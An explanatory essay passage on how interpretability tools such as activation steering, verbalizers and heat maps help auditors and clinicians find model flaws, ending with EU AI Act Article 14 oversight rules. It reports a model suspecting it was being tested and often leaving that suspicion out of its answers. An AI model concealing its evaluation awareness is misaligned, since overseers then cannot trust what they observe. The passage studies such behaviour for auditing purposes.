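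A model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the belief and see whether the measurement changed too. They did this by making the tests more realistic and by steering the model. To steer it, they took the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matching prompt that did not, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked. In all six tests where they steered in both directions, adding the difference raised the share of transcripts with signs of suspicion, and subtracting it lowered the share.

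This shows that the verbalizer responds to the added direction. It is weaker evidence that an unsteered model's activations represent a suspicion of being tested, because a working verbalizer should mention tests when activations that represent a test are inserted. The realism experiment is more convincing on this point because it changed only the user's prompt and did not edit the activations, though some of the differences it found were small enough to be noise.

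In these audits, the displays were most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Anthropic advises corroborating an explanation with independent methods before fully trusting it. This takes time, access to training data and a second set of tools, all of which a company's own auditors have but a clinician with a patient waiting lacks.

### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used sanity checks to show that some heat maps did not depend on what a network had learned. In 2022, they asked whether an explanation can reveal that a model relies on a misleading signal if the reviewer doesn't already know what the signal is. So that they would know the signal themselves, they trained image classifiers on data to which they had added artificial ones, such as a blurred background that went with one category. They then tested heat maps, measures of how strongly a network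 uses a named concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer.

These methods were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially if it had no clear location, like a blur. A reviewer who suspects blurred backgrounds can make two versions of a picture and compare the results, but one who doesn't will see a heat map spread over the whole photograph and have no reason to think of blur. The heat maps also produced false alarms by making a classifier appear to rely on a signal that it did not use.

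The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had a harder task because they had no particular reason to suspect that a pneumonia model was using age, and the highlighted bones did not make this clear. If someone had warned them that the model might overdiagnose elderly patients, checking the patient's date of birth would have been a better safeguard than the heat map. The radiologists in the myopathy study, by contrast, saw highlights in the wrong places, which may have been faults in the maps and not in the model.

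Auditors can examine many conversations, alter the input and repeat a test, so they can turn a vague suspicion into a hypothesis and check it, but they still need the suspicion to begin with. The agents that searched for "reward model" found the answer almost at once because they had guessed the right words, while the agents that guessed the wrong stage of training usually missed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the main attraction of text explanations. They say it is hard to imagine what question anyone could have asked in advance to uncover the problem in the Russian case. The verbalizer gets no question, so it also has no hint about which answer the auditor expects. But the auditors had already seen the language switching in the model's output and lacked only the cause, so the display did not reveal an unsuspected flaw. The model's suspicion that it was being tested comes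 closer to one, because the model often left it out of its answers, but Anthropic's auditors were already looking for it.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and stop it safely.

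Two further requirements are directly relevant to displays. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

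Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so it does not require anyone to supply a heat map or a feature display. Its aim is correct interpretation, but it sets no test for whether a tool achieves this. A hospital could give its staff heat maps and a warning about automation bias, and its clinicians might still lose as much accuracy to a biased model as those in Jabbour's trial. Awareness of a bias is also a weaker safeguard than the changes to the task that have reduced over-reliance in experiments, such as making people wait or answer first.

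The duty concerns people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A developer's audit of a general-purpose model before release, such as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, is a different activity.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Under the original Act, those products included medical devices.
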